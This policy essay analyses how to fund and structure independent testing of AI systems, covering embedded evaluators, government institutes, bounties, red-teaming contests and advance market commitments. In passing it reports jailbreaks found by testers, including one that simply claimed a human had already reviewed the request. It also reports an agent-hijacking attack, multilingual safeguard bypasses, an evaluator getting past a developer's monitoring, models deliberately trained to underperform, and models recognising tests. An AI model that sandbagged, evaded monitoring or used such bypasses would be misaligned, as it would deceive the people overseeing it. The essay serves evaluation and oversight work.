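Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way bank regulators station examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and American law would let it choose another evaluator next year.

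### OpenAI's four assessors

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it could still create demand for audits, because having no auditor would embarrass a company that had signed publicly.

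OpenAI cited the accord when it announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and separately test its monitoring. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct them during training.

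The published terms show how much the word "embedded" can cover:

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, close to that of internal risk teams | No veto; METR can challenge redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow; reviews the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |

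Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm. The restriction on publishing protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes it harder for Apollo to use concerns that employees raise.

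Critics say the agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

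Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms and approves many of the people involved. Too little time can weaken an assessment as much as too little access. The magazine also points to the earlier investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, for which three outside researchers had six days on site. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

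Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise, but welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and chose capable partners. Both points seem right. Apollo and METR should learn things that no outside test of a finished model could reveal, but OpenAI wrote or negotiated every limit on what they can see. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. According to a report Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, but Goodfire declined.

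### Is METR independent?

The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who doubt METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic employees or investors. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR accepts only model access and tokens for its risk assessments.

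The reply addresses payment but not everything Sacks raised. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic would lose money if a report damaged the company, and researchers may find it hard to criticise friends. METR could publish its large donors' holdings in AI companies and keep staff with close personal ties off the relevant assessments. In its favour, METR reported that it had got past Anthropic's monitoring, a result that a captured evaluator would have been tempted to withhold.

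Access may be a bigger problem than money. Brundage and colleagues, including METR staff, point out that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' help, but it can't study how a closed model was trained unless the developer cooperates. Donations protect an evaluator's income, but it still needs a rule or a long contract to protect its access.

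### Laws that create demand

A law can guarantee access by requiring developers to admit an evaluator, but access alone may not produce trustworthy evaluations. In Gujarat, the court created demand for audits in 1996 but let factories choose their auditors, so they bought cheap reports that nobody trusted. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that a legal requirement can encourage auditors to produce poor work, especially while good auditors are scarce.

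The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tries to allow for this shortage by requiring developers that sign it to get independent outside evaluations unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but developers have an incentive to sign because regulators presume that those that follow the code comply with the EU's AI Act. By January 2026 many developers had signed, although Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The exception is sensible, but it gives a reluctant developer a reason not to search hard. An official list of qualified evaluators with free capacity would make it easier to check whether a developer could have found one.

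California has focused more on the auditors. SB 813 bars payments that depend on an audit's result but lets the developer choose the auditor. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to expose a bad auditor and harder for that auditor to find new clients, which raises b and K. It would not change r, because an honest auditor could still lose its client. California could change that by having the Government Operations Agency, which designates auditors under SB 813, assign an auditor to each developer, while developers pay for the audits.

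## Government testing institutes, bounties and prizes

A government can also test AI systems itself, or pay outsiders for the faults they find and the tests they build. Free public testing lowers c, the cost of a test in the first section's inequality. It can also produce tests that would help every developer but none would fund alone. A *bounty* pays people for each valid fault they report, and a *prize* pays whoever does best at a set task. An *advance market commitment* is a promise to buy a future product at a stated price if someone develops it.

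### What the institutes and developers exchange

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Both test models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all joined the American scheme by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

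Working with government gives developers expertise that they can't hire. A company without access to classified information about weapons will have trouble telling which of its model's answers are dangerous. In FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic gave this as a reason for supporting the American institute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to build a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in early tests.

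The British institute also gives away Inspect, a program for writing and running evaluations. Other researchers can use it instead of building their own, and METR has switched to it.

In return, governments get access to unreleased models. Developers often give the American centre versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to discuss a virus may still be able to give detailed information about it, and a criminal might find a way past the refusal. The AI Security Institute says it also gets privileged access to information about how companies develop their models, which lets it advise them on safety decisions.

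Developers don't want to hand over their models, and governments don't want to reveal their classified questions. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American centre has been working on this problem with the nonprofit OpenMined.

### Money, staff and independence

The British institute has far more money. It had £66m in the 2025/26 financial year, and its parent ministry, DSIT, planned to give it £60m a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government added £120m, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spent the extra money evenly over the last three years of the plan, it would have £100m a year. It employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to public supercomputers.

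It also funds outside research with more than £15m in grants. One programme, the £5m Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects. Grants like these can pay for a test method that all developers could use, whereas a grant to a developer usually pays for tests of that developer's own systems.

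The American centre gets $10m a year, about a seventh of what METR raised from donors in six months. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent leader, its staff now report informally to a White House office, and it has stopped publishing its research. The White House had told it in June to stop issuing public reports, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre has no permanent basis in law, so a future administration could close it.

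A good public report can win customers, so ending publication lowers R, the reward for testing. It also lowers D, the cost of knowing about a fault, because rivals and plaintiffs don't learn of it. Developers may then be more willing to hand over models without safeguards, but the public can't tell whether anyone acted on the results.

The centre is also no longer the only American body that tests models. An executive order of June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI systems' hacking ability. If a model passes the test's threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days to examine it before it is released to selected partners. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but hasn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

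The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. This would add a check inside the classified system without making anything sensitive public.

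In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that the American centre isn't independent of the industry, because it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as companies' main point of contact in government. This is a fair criticism of any institute that a developer can shut out. No developer pays the centre, but like METR, it depends on developers for access. Hatheway would rather fund a network of independent laboratories at universities and nonprofits, which would test for a wider range of harms and publish their results.

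### Faults the institutes found

In their first joint test, in November 2024, the institutes examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of hacking tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. Testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic learned little from this, because researchers already knew that other models had similar weaknesses.

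Later tests led to fixes. In 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over its session and posed as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse.

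Anthropic gave both institutes access to the filters that guard its models. The institutes found several *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In one, the testers simply claimed that a human had already reviewed the request. Another was complex enough that Anthropic rebuilt part of the system instead of patching it. These accounts come from the companies, which would probably say less about a fault they had not fixed.

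The British institute has found a *universal jailbreak*, one method that works on many forbidden requests, in every system it has tested. But its testers needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Better safeguards probably explain most of the increase, although the figures don't measure how much the institute's own reports contributed.

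### Does free testing replace the developer's own?

A developer may cut its own testing if the government offers similar tests for free. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious fault that would cost the developer $80m after release, and the developer's own $3m test would catch half of such faults. The test saves the developer $4m on average, so it runs the test. A public institute then offers a free test that also catches half of them, independently. The developer's test now helps only when the institute's test misses the fault, so it saves an average of $2m, less than it costs, and the developer drops it. Taxpayers have paid for a test, but the chance of catching the fault is still one half.

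The developer will keep its own test if it would be expensive to let the institute find the fault first. If K is the cost of a late discovery, such as a delayed release, the developer's own test saves it

5% × (½K + ½ × $80m)

which is more than $3m if K is above $40m. For a developer that makes $1m a day, that is a delay of 40 days. The institute can raise K by testing near the release date and giving developers a reason to wait for the result. It can also avoid replacing private tests by looking for different faults. If only people with classified knowledge can run a test, the developer has no equivalent test to drop.

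Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger for AI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, but a company would want that whether free testing improved its models or just saved it money. For research in general, the economists Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 33 studies in 2000, about a third of which reported that public funding replaced private spending.

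The use of private evaluators is growing, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if developers hire their own evaluators. One answer is that government institutes can run classified tests and back-check the private evaluators' work. The colleges that repeated Gujarat's pollution readings were useful because they didn't compete for the same clients, and a government institute wouldn't either.

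### What bounties cost per fault

A bounty sponsor pays testers only for the faults they find. The best evidence on whether this saves money comes from computer security. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner examined three years of bounties for two web browsers, Chrome and Firefox. Outsiders working for bounties found 28% of the security flaws patched and announced in Chrome during that period, and 24% of those in Firefox.

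The US Defense Department tried a bug bounty in spring 2016 with Hack the Pentagon, which covered a few of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered and over 250 sent at least one report. Officials accepted 138 faults as valid and new.

| Programme | Cost | Faults paid for or accepted | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $580,000 | 501 | $1,160 |
| Firefox | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 |
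| Hack the Pentagon | $150,000 | 138 | $1,090 |

Finifter and colleagues assumed that a security employee costs $150,000 a year, or $450,000 over the three years. To match the bounties' cost per flaw, one employee would have had to find about 390 flaws in Chrome or 150 in Firefox, and neither company's most productive researcher found that many. But the bounty costs include only the rewards, not the pay of the people who checked the reports, and employees also fix flaws and help prevent new ones.

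Hack the Pentagon cost $150,000, and Ash Carter, then defence secretary, said that hiring a firm to do the same work would have cost more than $1m. The comparison is less convincing because a firm would have searched the websites systematically and reported what it had covered. Bounties cost less partly because most participants are paid nothing, and only about half of the $150,000 went to the hackers, or roughly $54 for each person who registered.

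Raising the reward doesn't bring in many more reports. In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng analysed data from the bounty platform HackerOne and estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to the reward is between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.15, doubling the reward would increase valid reports by 11%. A programme that paid $1,000 each for 100 reports would then pay $2,000 each for 111, so each extra report would cost about $11,000. Many hackers also want to learn or build a reputation, which would explain why money has so little effect. Sridhar and Ng also found that programmes get fewer valid reports as they age, probably because people have already found the easy faults.

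### What AI bounties pay for

AI developers offer most of the current bounties. OpenAI has invited vetted researchers to attack its safeguards against biological misuse, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer all ten test questions. Anthropic ran a public contest in February 2025 in which 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking its filters. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000, or about $15 per hour of participants' time, which is far less than a professional red-teamer would charge.

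In an earlier round, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a stricter prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. This is some evidence that the prototype was strong, but an unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret because the best attackers may not have taken part or may have kept a successful attack to themselves.

These contests work because the organisers could define success in advance as getting answers to a fixed list of questions. Many AI faults are harder to define. Google's bounty programme for AI products pays up to $30,000 for attacks such as tricking an assistant into unlocking someone's front door, but excludes jailbreaks that only make a model write something objectionable. People can more easily agree on whether a door opened than on whether an answer was biased or manipulative.

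The randomness of AI systems makes faults hard to reproduce. If an attack works 5% of the time and a judge tries it ten times, the judge has a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed. OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, deals with this by requiring attacks that hijack its agents to work at least half the time. The rule makes judging easier, but an attack that works 5% of the time is still dangerous if a criminal can automate thousands of attempts.

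It is also unclear what counts as one fault. A single weakness may allow a thousand differently worded attacks. A sponsor that pays for each wording will get trivial variations, but one that pays only for the first gives people no reason to find out how far the weakness extends. Some faults don't appear in a single conversation. To show that a model flatters lonely users until they depend on it, a researcher would have to follow many people for months and compare them with others, which few would do for the chance of a bounty.

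Sponsors also have to find the real faults among the reports. The open-source software project curl ended its cash bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written by AI. If only one report in 20 is valid and each takes two hours to check, staff spend 40 hours for each real fault they find. Legal protection would encourage more people to take part in bounties, but it wouldn't reduce this work.

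### Public red-teaming exercises

A government can bring together a large and varied group of people to attack a model and find faults that depend on language, culture or judgement. The White House supported such an exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, where 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models.

NIST followed this in 2024 with an online exercise open to any adult living in the US. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled to attack three language models. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film guide to reveal how stories end. The spoilers were presumably a harmless stand-in for confidential information.

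The organisers selected the 30 best performers for an exercise in Virginia that October. Participants found 139 new ways past the safeguards of several AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Meta's Llama model, for example, would explain how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. A team that tested only in English would have missed this, which is good evidence for recruiting widely. The participants also tried using NIST's list of AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to use.

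NIST never published the report on the exercise. People familiar with it told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Company representatives had attended and could have fixed their own products, but other developers couldn't learn from the attacks. Without the report, no one can compare the volunteers with professional red-teamers who had the same time and access.

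Singapore held a similar exercise in late 2024, covering nine countries and their languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced data for new benchmarks, which the government was working to develop. That may be the most lasting use of public red-teaming, because developers can run a benchmark on every new model but can't easily bring hundreds of volunteers back.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

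The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest to build AI tools that find and repair security flaws in software. The US defence research agency DARPA announced it in 2023 and held the final in August 2025. It offered $29.5m in total. Seven small companies got $1m each to take part. About 40 teams entered the semi-final, and the best seven won $2m each. In the final, Team Atlanta won $4m, Trail of Bits $3m and Theori $1.5m.

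DARPA planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, so the judges knew what the tools should find. The finalists' tools found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted and produced repairs for 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

At $29.5m for 18 real flaws, or about $1.6m each, the prize would have been very poor value as a bounty. But the finalists agreed to release their tools as open-source software, so anyone can now use them to find more flaws. The tools found a much larger share of the planted flaws in the final than in the semi-final a year earlier. However, commercial AI models also got much better at programming that year, and the contest had no comparison group, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the prize.

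The payments worked partly like grants, since DARPA had paid out $21m of the $29.5m before the final. This let in small teams that couldn't have worked unpaid for two years in the hope of winning. A prize for a new AI evaluation would need similar early payments if the organisers wanted entries from universities and nonprofits.

The contest tested AI tools on ordinary software, and did not test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A contest that did could also judge entries by planting known faults. Britain's 2026 Budget includes a £15m AI Challenge Prize, but techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the prize will focus on healthcare at first.

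### A promise to buy vaccines

A prize rewards someone for making a product, but doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. An advance market commitment pays for each use. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers had little reason to build factories to supply poor countries, because they expected low prices and feared that buyers would push prices down further once the factories were built.

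In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5bn to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers that joined agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund added another $3.50 for roughly the first fifth of the doses, to help pay for the factories. Each manufacturer's maximum share of the fund was proportional to the supply it promised, so one that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million target, could receive up to $225m. An independent committee decided whether a vaccine qualified, which required it to cover the strains that caused most of the disease in poor countries.

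Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, who had helped to develop the idea, reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had been immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The pneumococcal vaccine's coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years faster than that of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

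That comparison suggests the commitment helped, but it involves only two vaccines, and they differed in other ways. Two of the three pneumococcal vaccines were already close to approval when donors made the promise, so the case is much better evidence that a commitment can get factories built than that it can get something invented.

### What a commitment to buy an AI evaluation would specify

Researchers already know how to build some AI evaluations and need only money. A government should order these under an ordinary contract. An advance market commitment makes more sense when officials can describe what a good test would do but don't know who could build one or how.

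"Biological risk" is too vague a description of what a test should measure, because a developer of tests could satisfy it with a school biology quiz. A usable definition might be whether a model can help someone with a biology degree but no laboratory experience complete a named list of steps. Surveys of experts can help officials choose the risk. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of research by importance and by how much $10m could achieve in two years. Six of the ten most promising areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. But most of the top areas were each rated by only three or four experts, so the ranking is a rough guide at best.

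The government needs proof that a prize-winning test detects what it claims to. It could copy DARPA and plant the answers, by training 20 models to hide a dangerous skill and requiring the test to catch at least 18. A test that catches 95% of such models on average would pass about 92% of the time, while one that catches 70% would pass less than 4% of the time. The rules would also have to limit false alarms, because otherwise a test that flagged every model would win.

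In 2025 the British institute and the research group FAR.AI tried something similar with a handful of models, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained some of the models to underperform on purpose, and another team couldn't reliably identify them. A commitment would therefore require a detection method that doesn't exist yet. Models trained to hide a skill may also differ from ones that learn to do so on their own, so passing would be necessary evidence but not conclusive.

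To stop developers from training on the questions, the contract could require new ones for each use and suspend payment if models scored much better on the old ones. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has started to grade models on data that developers don't have. New questions don't stop models from recognising tests, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report has become more common. The supplier would therefore also have to show that results stayed the same when it made the test look more like ordinary use.

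**Price and number of uses.** Suppose a test costs $10m to develop, a team has a 50% chance of success, and each use costs $0.2m to run. The government promises to buy 40 uses, enough for nine developers to take the test about three times every two years for three years. A single team breaks even if

0.5 × 40 × (P − $0.2m) = $10m

where P is the price per use. That gives a price of $0.7m. If two teams try independently and share the uses when both succeed, each expects fewer sales and needs a higher price.

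| Invented figures | One team | Two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even price per use | $0.70m | $0.87m |
| Chance of getting a working test | 50% | 75% |
| Most the government could pay | $28m | $35m |
| Expected cost to the government | $14m | $26m |

A grant to one team would also cost $14m on average, $10m for development and $4m for running the test when it worked. The commitment's advantage is that the government pays nothing if the test fails, and the supplier earns its money only by keeping the test valid through all 40 uses. A team that can't afford to lose $10m would still need a grant or an investor.

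Counting uses also requires a rule about who chooses them. Poor countries wanted a vaccine that worked, so their demand was a useful check on quality. If AI developers chose among qualifying tests, they would favour the most lenient supplier, as under the client-pays model. An institute should therefore decide which models to test and which supplier to use, and developers would have to agree in advance to give access.

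Suppliers must also believe that the government will pay several years later. The vaccine donors signed binding contracts, and the World Bank guaranteed the money. A promise that depended on the American centre's yearly budget would be much less credible, because the centre's name, leadership and instructions have changed so often.
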